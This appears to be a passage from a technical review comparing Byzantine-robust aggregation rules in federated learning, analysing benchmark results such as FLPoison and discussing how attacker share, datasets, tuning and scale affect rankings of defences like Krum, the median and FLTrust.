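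For Krum, the leaderboard's six attacks amount to about two separate tests. The Fang column is also suspicious, because that attack was designed to make Krum select a false vector and seems never to have succeeded. It reduced the plain average's accuracy to 13.4%, which suggests that the false vectors were too long for Krum to accept. The attack's search for a shorter vector may have failed or stopped too early. Logging how often a rule selects a false vector would settle such questions, and adding a column with no attack would show whether 90.9% is Krum's normal accuracy.

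### The FLPoison benchmark

The largest comparison is FLPoison, by Zhang and colleagues. It combines 15 attacks, 17 defences, two datasets, two training loops, and IID and heterogeneous data, for a total of 2,040 settings. The training loops are FedSGD and a version of FedAvg with five local passes per round. Eight of the attacks are gradient attacks, and most of the other seven are backdoors. The MNIST experiments train LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, for 500 rounds with 50 agents, 24 of them Byzantine.

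The table gives average accuracy on MNIST for the gradient attacks. The right-hand column averages over both training loops and both kinds of data.

| Rule | Main idea | FedSGD, IID | All settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | Compares vectors with one from clean server data | 95.4% | 92.0% |
| DnC | Removes vectors far along the main direction of variation | 95.1% | 83.3% |
| Norm clipping | Shortens long vectors, then averages | 82.6% | 77.9% |
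| FLAME | Groups vectors by direction, clips them and adds noise | 94.4% | 76.6% |
| SignGuard | Filters by length and by the signs of the entries | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Auror | Groups agents by selected coordinates and keeps the majority | 85.6% | 73.8% |
| Coordinate-wise median | Median of each coordinate | 91.9% | 72.5% |
| FoolsGold | Gives less weight to agents that behave alike | 85.1% | 70.3% |
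| CRFL | Clips the model and adds noise | 73.9% | 68.9% |
| Centered clipping | Limits each vector's pull | 73.2% | 66.8% |
| DeepSight | Groups agents by signs of what data they trained on | 80.1% | 66.3% |
| Plain average | No defence | 71.2% | 62.4% |
| Geometric median | Minimises total distance to the vectors | 66.2% | 59.5% |
| Trimmed mean | Drops extreme values in each coordinate | 72.6% | 59.1% |
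| Krum | Selects the vector with the closest neighbours | 70.4% | 58.4% |
| Multi-Krum | Averages several such vectors | 70.3% | 57.2% |
| Bulyan | Krum followed by trimming | 69.8% | 56.4% |
| Bucketing | Averages small groups, then applies Krum | 52.1% | 38.5% |

Six of the 17 defences, including several of the best-known rules, did worse than no defence. The number of attackers explains much of this. With 50 agents, Krum's guarantee covers at most 23 attackers and Bulyan's at most 11. Bucketing in pairs before Krum also allows at most 11. With 24 attackers, a random pairing leaves only about seven of the 25 pairs free of false vectors.

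Krum becomes much more vulnerable as attackers approach half of the agents. In this setup, with 24 attackers, Krum scores each vector by its distances to its 24 nearest neighbours. If the attackers all send the same vector, each copy has 23 neighbours at distance zero, so its score includes only one distance to an honest vector, while an honest vector's score includes 24. If honest vectors scatter evenly in many dimensions, Krum therefore selects a false vector up to about seven times as far from the honest mean as a typical honest one. With only five attackers, the limit is about 1.1 times. In Zhang and colleagues' appendix, Krum's average accuracy on MNIST fell by about 35% as the number of attackers rose from 5 to 24, while the averages for DnC and FLTrust fell by about 1%.

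This probably also explains why Bulyan does so much better on the leaderboard. Label flipping and sign flipping did only moderate harm to plain averaging there, as they would if attackers were a small minority. FLPoison's MNIST experiments are a severe stress test, and they don't show how Krum or Bulyan perform when there are few enough attackers for their guarantees to hold.

The ranking changed again under backdoor attacks. Zhang and colleagues measured how often the model gave images with the attacker's trigger the attacker's chosen label. Averaged over the seven attacks on MNIST, the rate was 77% with plain averaging, 53% with DnC, 29% with Krum and 19% with FLTrust. Krum and plain averaging had similar accuracy on clean images, at 88.4% and 89.6%. A ranking for gradient attacks therefore shouldn't guide the choice of a defence against backdoors.

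### What the averages hide

FLPoison's averages for gradient attacks appear to include the runs without an attack. For FedSGD with IID data, the average over all 18 rows is 77.9%. Zhang and colleagues' separate table of attacks gives the same average if the attack-free result is included as a ninth condition, but 75.5% for the eight attacks alone. Each defence's average is therefore somewhat higher than its accuracy under attack.

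More seriously, an average can mix near-perfect and collapsed runs. Krum's 58.4% is the mean over 36 combinations of condition, training loop and data split. It could come from 36 mediocre results, or from 20 results of 97% and 16 of 10%. In the second case, Krum would be an excellent defence against some attacks and useless against others, and none of its results would be near the average.

Half of the rows in the table score between 66% and 74% under FedSGD with IID data. Six results of 97% and three of 10% would average 68%, so many of these rules may have collapsed in about three of the nine conditions. They may have collapsed under different attacks, and an operator choosing between them would want to know which attacks caused each rule to fail.

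An average above 89% rules out a collapse, because eight results of 99% and one of 11% average 89%. FLTrust, DnC, FLAME and the median all average above 89% under FedSGD with IID data. On heterogeneous data, only FLTrust does, and only with several local passes.

The FLPoison paper and its appendix don't give results for individual pairs of attack and defence, so readers can't check the other rows without running the published code. Li, Ngai and Voigt published every result, and the table gives their accuracies on MNIST with FedSGD and IID data. They tested IPM at two strengths. Their own rule, ClippedClustering, shortens long vectors, groups the vectors by direction and averages the largest group.

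| Rule | IPM, ε = 0.5 | IPM, ε = 100 | Sign flipping | Label flipping | ALIE | Noise | Mean | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 96.2% | 10.3% | 95.2% | 96.7% | 97.0% | 11.4% | 67.8% | 10.3% |
| Krum | 88.6% | 96.2% | 95.5% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 96.2% | 94.8% | 88.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 93.9% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 95.2% | 96.3% | 93.6% | 93.8% | 89.0% |
| Median | 90.7% | 89.1% | 94.8% | 95.3% | 96.1% | 94.7% | 93.4% | 89.1% |
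| Centered clipping | 96.2% | 0.8% | 95.2% | 96.7% | 97.0% | 10.1% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| ClippedClustering | 96.9% | 97.0% | 95.5% | 96.8% | 96.9% | 92.7% | 96.0% | 92.7% |

The plain average has a mean of 67.8%, but none of its six results is near that figure, since four are at least 95% and the other two are collapses. Krum, the trimmed mean and the median rank in that order by mean result and in the reverse order by worst case, but their worst cases differ by only half a percentage point, so neither order is convincing. ClippedClustering ranks first by both measures, though it had the advantage of being tested by its designers.

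### Why benchmarks disagree about the median

Zhang and colleagues list the median among the best defences against gradient attacks, but Li and colleagues, in their Blades tests, found it, the trimmed mean and the geometric median vulnerable to several attacks. Both groups rate DnC highly.

The dataset is part of the explanation, since Blades used Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 but not MNIST. Li, Ngai and Voigt's results show how much this can matter for the median under ALIE with IID data:

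| Dataset and training loop | No attack | ALIE |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FedSGD | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-10, FedSGD | 78.8% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10, FedAvg | 80.7% | 76.5% |

Li, Ngai and Voigt attribute ALIE's failure on MNIST to the small spread of honest updates, which limits the size of the attack's shift. They suggest that several local steps also reduce the spread. They used a different network for each dataset, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the images. Even so, a median that looks safe on MNIST can fail completely on a harder task.

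The median also did well on CIFAR-10 in FLPoison, where its average of 68.8% was the third highest, behind FLTrust and DnC, so the dataset can't be the whole explanation. Attack strength probably accounts for the median's good result there. ALIE was weak in those runs, and average accuracy under FedSGD with IID data was 74.4%, compared with 74.7% without an attack. Blades appears to have used a much larger shift, and the median fell far behind the plain average there.

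The training recipes differed too. FLPoison's attack-free accuracy of 74.7% on CIFAR-10 is low for a residual network, which can reach about 95%. Its listed settings cut the learning rate to a hundredth of its value halfway through training and again after 80% of the rounds, so the model could learn little in the second half. A model that stops improving early may also accumulate less of the slow drift that ALIE relies on. Li, Ngai and Voigt found that all their rules, including the plain average, resisted ALIE better with larger batches.

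Finally, Zhang and colleagues summarised their results by averaging over eight attacks, several of which the median handles well, while Li and colleagues focused on the attacks under which it failed. These summaries can both be accurate, because the median is a reasonable defence against obvious attacks on an easy task, but small coordinated shifts can defeat it when honest vectors are widely spread. Running ALIE at a full standard deviation in FLPoison's CIFAR-10 setup, with nothing else changed, would test how much of the disagreement comes from attack strength.

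### When plain averaging is the best rule

Plain averaging belongs in every table as a baseline, and it is sometimes the best choice. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied agents that follow the training procedure correctly but have mislabeled data.

Suppose a fraction δ of the agents has wrong labels. Let ḡ be the mean of the honest gradients and b the mean of the poisoned ones. The plain average is

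(1 − δ)ḡ + δb,

which lies δ‖b − ḡ‖ from the honest mean. An agent with wrong labels still computes a real gradient on real images, so its distance from ḡ has some limit A. The error of the plain average is then at most δA. In a gradient attack there is no such limit.

The error of a robust rule depends instead on how much the honest agents differ. If every honest gradient is within ξ of ḡ, the rule guarantees an error of at most ρξ for some constant ρ. Peng and colleagues prove that ρ can't be smaller than δ/(1 − 2δ) when δ is below one third. With 10% of the agents poisoned, the best possible guarantee is therefore 0.125ξ, compared with 0.1A for the plain average.

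The comparison then depends on A and ξ. With IID data, honest gradients are nearly alike, so ξ is much smaller than A and robust rules have the better guarantee. If each agent holds a single class, an honest agent's gradient is about as unusual as a mislabelled one, so A and ξ are similar in size and the plain average has the better guarantee. Its advantage grows with the share of poisoned agents, δ. At δ = 0.4, the trimmed mean's bound on the squared error is 25 times as large as the plain average's, ignoring constant factors. Peng and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the plain average by more than a constant factor in this case, unless it knows which agents are poisoned.

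The experiments used ten agents, one of them with flipped labels, and the results mostly fit the theory. On IID MNIST data, a linear model trained with the plain average was clearly less accurate than one trained with the robust rules, though a small neural network did well with every rule. When each agent held images of only one digit, the plain average was the most accurate rule for both models, and the trimmed mean failed with the neural network.

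All the rules scored below the attack-free baseline in that last setting. Some of the loss was unavoidable. The poisoned agent held all the images of one digit, so even a perfect rule couldn't have scored much above 90%.

These results support plain averaging where the server's operator can trust the agents' software but not their labels, and where agents hold very different data. They don't support using it where agents can send anything. On the leaderboard, plain averaging reached 93.3% under label flipping, ahead of Krum, but 9.8% under Gaussian noise.

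### Conditions for a fair ranking

Tuning can change a ranking as easily as the choice of attacks can. Bolatov and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each configuration on MNIST. Their two methods with a decaying rate usually did best between 0.1 and 1, while training with a constant rate needed smaller values. One shared learning rate would have put some methods at a disadvantage.

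A fair procedure gives every rule the same number of tuning runs and the same validation images. It also keeps each rule's settings fixed across all attacks, because the operator of a real server doesn't know which attack is coming. Tuning a rule separately for each attack makes its worst case look better than a real server could achieve.

Rules with extra settings can easily perform badly because those settings were poorly chosen. In Li, Ngai and Voigt's MNIST results with FedSGD and IID data, centered clipping matched the plain average to within 0.01 points under four of the six attacks, and both failed under the same two. The clipping radius was probably so large that the rule clipped almost nothing. If so, its low mean reflects that choice of radius, and a smaller one might have done much better.

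Every rule that needs an estimate of f should also get the same one. FLPoison's results suggest that this didn't happen. With 50 agents and f = 24, the trimmed mean should discard 48 of the 50 values in each coordinate and average the middle two, which is the same as taking the median. Yet under FedSGD with IID data, the median scored 91.9% and the trimmed mean 72.6%, so the trimmed mean probably discarded far fewer than 48 values.

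Karimireddy and colleagues recommend that anyone who claims robustness should state the share of Byzantine agents they assumed. They describe that share as a choice about how difficult to make an attack, and suggest 5% to 10% when attackers are likely to be few, since this hardly slows training. Testing at several values of f shows the drawbacks of each choice. With 50 agents, f = 5, 11 and 23 would be informative, because Bulyan's guarantee holds up to 11 and Krum's up to 23. A further test could give the rules that need an estimate of f a value of 5 when there are 10 attackers. The median and the geometric median don't use an estimate, so they may perform better relative to the other rules in that test.

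The results table should include failed runs, because leaving them out of an average would inflate the score of a rule that crashes on hard cases. In FLPoison, Zhang and colleagues have no CIFAR-10 results for FoolsGold because its settings caused errors, and they mark the gaps. A cautious ranking counts a failure caused by the rule as a collapse, but the experimenter can repeat a run that failed because a machine broke down.

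Computing time can also determine which rule to use when several have similar accuracy. On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues found that most rules based on simple statistics, including Krum, Bulyan and the median, took 15 to 53 times as long as plain averaging. DnC took 735 times as long and FoolsGold 1,634 times. The added time may still be small, because averaging 50 small vectors takes almost no time. It would be more useful to report seconds per round alongside the agents' training time. Running time also depends on the number of agents. Krum compares every pair of vectors, so it takes about four times as long when the number of agents doubles.

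Rules that need clean data on the server should have their own table. FLTrust leads FLPoison's MNIST ranking by almost nine points, but its server trains on trustworthy images from the same distribution as the agents' data. Many federated systems exist because the server has no such data. Among the rules that work without it, DnC comes first. A suitable baseline for FLTrust would be a model trained only on the server's clean images. If that model is nearly as accurate as FLTrust, the agents' updates add little.

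## What MNIST results say about larger and real systems

A typical MNIST test simulates a few dozen agents, makes a fifth or more of them Byzantine and has every agent take part in every round. This resembles a consortium of banks or hospitals, which Khan and colleagues call a cross-silo system. It is much less like what they call a cross-device system, such as a phone keyboard that learns from millions of devices, where an attacker would control a tiny share of the devices and each would rarely take part. Only 24% of the 50 defence papers they surveyed tested a cross-device system.

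### A few devices from a large population

Cross-silo systems have up to about 100 agents. Cross-device systems have anywhere from a few thousand to billions, and the server picks a small random group for each round. The aggregator receives n vectors per round in both cases, so a single round with the same vectors is equally hard, and the differences appear over many rounds.

Khan and colleagues' largest experiment uses text from the programming site Stack Overflow and treats each of 342,477 users as an agent. The server samples 50 agents in each of 1,500 rounds, so agents send 75,000 updates, an average of about 0.22 per agent. Roughly 80% of agents never take part. By contrast, in a 500-round MNIST test with full participation, every attacker sends 500 false vectors. The table shows what different shares of attackers would mean in the Stack Overflow system.

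| Share of attackers | Devices controlled | Average false updates per round | Rounds with no attacker | False updates in the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 68,500 | 10 | almost none | 15,000 |
| 5% | 17,100 | 2.5 | 8% | 3,750 |
| 2% | 6,850 | 1 | 36% | 1,500 |
| 0.01% | 34 | 0.005 | 99.5% | 7 or 8 |

Even the 20% row differs from an MNIST test with 10 attackers among 50 agents, because the number of attackers varies from round to round. A trimmed mean that discards the 10 highest and 10 lowest values would face more than 10 attackers in 42% of rounds. It would have to discard 17 from each end to cover the number of attackers in 99% of rounds. Bulyan's guarantee, which allows at most 11 attackers among 50 agents, would fail in 29% of rounds. The attackers' share varies more in smaller samples. If the server sampled only 10 agents per round, attackers would make up half or more of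 the sample in about 3% of rounds, which never happens in a test with full participation and 20% attackers. No rule that relies on an honest majority has a guarantee in those rounds.

Client momentum can't reduce the noise in a device's gradients if the device takes part only once, because there are no earlier gradients to average. FLDetector also relies on each client's earlier updates, and Khan and colleagues consider it incompatible with cross-device systems. Centered clipping is easier to use in such systems because it can start from the previous aggregate, which the server keeps.

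### Plain averaging on Stack Overflow

Khan and colleagues trained a small recurrent language model on the Stack Overflow data and attacked plain averaging with Stat-Opt. With 20% attackers, the attack did considerable damage, but they consider that share unrealistic because it would mean breaking into 60,000 devices in a system of about 300,000 agents. As they lowered the share, the damage shrank and then disappeared. They say in one sentence that the attack had no effect below 5% and in another that it had none below 2%. The 2% figure is safer to quote because both statements imply no effect below it.

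The conclusion that plain averaging is robust at large scale goes too far. When 2% of participants are attackers, a round includes one attacker on average, and a single false vector can ruin a plain average if its norm is large enough. The experiment therefore shows only that this attack, at the strength tested, was too weak with so few attackers.

Other standard attacks also weaken when attackers make up a small share of the agents, unless the attacker retunes them. With one sign-flipping attacker among 50 agents and λ = 1, the plain average keeps 96% of the honest gradient, but any λ above 49 would reverse the average's direction. ALIE's usual formula gives z ≈ 0.25 for 10 attackers among 50 and no useful shift for one or two.

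The server's optimizer, Adam, may also have helped. It divides each coordinate of an update by a running average of that coordinate's recent size, which limits how far one enormous update can move the model. But the same update would inflate the running average and could make honest steps tiny for many rounds. A test at small shares should therefore include a very long false vector and compare plain averaging with a version that caps the length of each update.

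By contrast, Khan and colleagues report that *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022) measured some harm to plain averaging at an even smaller share of attackers, 0.01%, on FEMNIST, CIFAR-10 and Purchase, a dataset of shopping records. The tasks differ from Stack Overflow's, and the populations probably do too. A share of 0.01% means one attacker per 10,000 agents, but FEMNIST has only 3,400 writers, so an experiment at that share has to enlarge the population or simulate the attacker's rare appearances in some other way.

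The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks. Khan and colleagues say only that the harm was above zero, and a loss of a fraction of a point could be random variation between runs. They also cite the earlier study as evidence that attacks weaken when attackers are few, which matches their own result. The share of attackers below which plain averaging is safe depends on the task and the attack, so neither 2% nor 0.01% is a general threshold.

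### Attacks under more realistic conditions

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, argue that research settings overstate the danger of attacks. Despite the title, they used simulations, not measurements of deployed systems. In each round, the server samples 10 of 100 agents and combines their updates using FedAvg with plain averaging. Between 1% and 10% of the agents are attackers, who can use one another's updates but can't see those of honest agents. The six datasets cover images, text and tabular data.

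In the "ideal" setting, agents hold similar data, have equally fast devices and never lose their connection. In the "practical" setting, their data differ, slower devices train for less time, and some updates never reach the server. Chen and colleagues published results only for backdoor attacks. Their software also includes ALIE, IPM and other attacks on overall accuracy, but they left those results out as incomplete, so their findings are only indirect evidence about accuracy under attack.

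Several backdoors succeeded almost every time on many datasets in the ideal setting. In the practical setting, success depended heavily on the data:

- On Texas100, a set of hospital records, an attack that targets unusual inputs still worked consistently, while three others were much weaker.
- On Purchase100, an attack that splits its trigger among several agents did well at one share of attackers, but accuracy on normal records collapsed at the same point, which an operator would notice.
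- On CIFAR-10 and both text datasets, several attacks remained highly successful.

Adding attackers didn't always make an attack more successful. Success could also vary widely late in training, so Chen and colleagues average it over the last 10% of rounds and report the variation.

The two settings differ in data, device speed and connections, so the comparison can't show which of these differences weakened the attacks. The practical setting still favors attackers because each agent has a one-in-ten chance of selection per round. An agent is therefore selected about 200 times in the 2,000-round image runs, compared with 0.22 times in the Stack Overflow system.

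Chen and colleagues use two calculations to show how much random sampling restricts an attacker. By their count, an attacker would need to control 71 of the 100 agents to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into a sample of 10, or 69 if the server never picks the same agent twice in a round. They also put the chance that an attack lasts five rounds in a row at 0.001%, but that is the chance that one particular agent is picked in all five. With 10 attackers among the 100 agents, there is about a 13% chance that at least one takes part in each of five given rounds, so sampling restricts a group that can take turns much less.

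In their survey of 14 software platforms for federated learning, all 14 offer FedAvg, but only three list Krum or Bulyan. Seven offer secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server see the sum of the updates but not the individual ones. Krum and the median need the individual updates, so they can't run in their ordinary form when it is used. MNIST tests differ from such systems because they almost always assume that the server can read every update.

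### From digits to text

Two 2026 papers tested the same training methods on image classifiers and language models. They measured the language models by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next character. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely characters, so lower is better.

Malinovsky and colleagues trained a 38-million-parameter model on TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories, with seven honest agents and two attackers. The table gives results without an attack and under an attack that shifts against the honest mean. The same formula sets the attack's strength for every dataset.

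| Optimizer | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy | TinyStories perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 86.4% → 72.0% | 19.1% → 4.4% | 5.04 → 6.68 |
| Normalized gradient descent | 95.3% → 87.5% | 29.8% → 10.9% | 3.62 → 3.70 |
| Muon | 99.0% → 98.5% | 65.4% → 61.0% | 1.88 → 1.92 |

The methods ranked in the same order on both harder tasks as on MNIST, but the MNIST results understated how badly a method could perform. Under attack, gradient descent still classified 72% of MNIST digits correctly, but only 4.4% of images in CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and a chance level of 1%.

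The order was also the same without an attack, so it may have carried over mainly because it reflects how well each optimizer trains. Resistance to the attack carried over less clearly. On MNIST, the attack cost Muon 0.5 points and normalized gradient descent 7.8. On TinyStories, it raised the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) by about 0.02 for both. The attack harmed gradient descent the most on both tasks, raising its loss by 0.28 on TinyStories.

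The language runs all used a geometric median, so these tests can't show whether a ranking of aggregators carries over to text. It may not, because the ranking can change even on one dataset. In Malinovsky and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests with mild attacks or none, plain averaging with bucketing matched or beat the geometric median with bucketing in all 12 comparisons. Under their stronger four-candidate attack, the geometric median was far ahead.

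Bolatov and colleagues varied the optimizer and the aggregator on two models, an MNIST classifier and a language model of about 400,000 parameters that predicts the next character in Shakespeare. Three of the 20 agents were Byzantine, and the server applied nearest-neighbor mixing before Krum, the geometric median or the coordinate-wise median. In their version of the mimic attack, attackers behave honestly for 50 steps and then send the honest mean multiplied by −2. Ranges in the table cover all three aggregators, and single figures are for one of them.

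| Training method | MNIST, reversed gradients | Text, reversed gradients | MNIST, mimic | Text, mimic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum, constant learning rate | 76.5–78.8% | 11.7 | 91.7% | 11.1 |
| Momentum, decaying learning rate | 81.8% | 12.3 | 92.2% | 12.6 |
| Normalized momentum, decaying learning rate | 86.0–86.1% | 10.2–10.3 | 91.1% | 10.1–10.7 |

Normalized momentum, the proposed method, ranked first on both tasks when attackers reversed their gradients. The other two methods ranked in a different order on each task, but their order on MNIST was uncertain because accuracy with the constant rate varied widely between seeds. Under the mimic attack, the three methods performed almost equally on MNIST but clearly differed on text, so a researcher who tested only on MNIST would have missed the difference.

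With normalized momentum under the mimic attack, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median both reached a perplexity of about 10.1 on text, while Krum did slightly worse at 10.65. The corresponding MNIST accuracies varied by about 4.6 points between seeds, so a small weakness in Krum would not be visible there.

Both language tests are limited evidence about large models. Perplexities of 10 to 12 on Shakespeare are poor, roughly what a model could achieve by counting which letter tends to follow which, so Bolatov and colleagues compared methods at an early stage of learning. Malinovsky and colleagues' model is much better trained, but its size allows an attack they didn't try. In a model with 38 million parameters, an attacker can fit a deviation of about 6,200 times the normal scatter into one coordinate, compared with 650 times in their MNIST network.

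### What a failure on MNIST is worth

Khan and colleagues don't dismiss small experiments, since cross-silo systems are widely used and have few agents. Small benchmarks are also useful more generally. A claim that a rule is robust covers every task that meets the claim's conditions, so a collapse on one such task refutes it, regardless of how much a success would have shown. Looking for a collapse on MNIST takes little compute, since it has 60,000 training images compared with 136 million examples in the Stack Overflow data.

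The refutation applies only under the conditions of the test. A collapse with 24 attackers among 50 agents is little evidence that the rule would fail in a keyboard app where 1% of devices are malicious. If the run without attackers also fails, the training recipe may be at fault. Some failures come from the small number of agents. A digit that only one agent holds in a small test might be held by hundreds of agents per round in a larger system. If none of these explanations applies, the rule's designers need to explain why it should do better on a harder task.

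Experimenters can also study many effects of scale on MNIST. Dividing the training images among 3,000 agents gives each of them 20, and sampling 50 agents per round takes no more computation per round than an ordinary 50-agent test with the same batch size. The number of attackers then varies between rounds, and each agent takes part in about one round in 60. Repeating the test with 20%, 5% and 1% attackers, and retuning the attack each time, would show how large the share of attackers must be before a robust rule does better than plain averaging.
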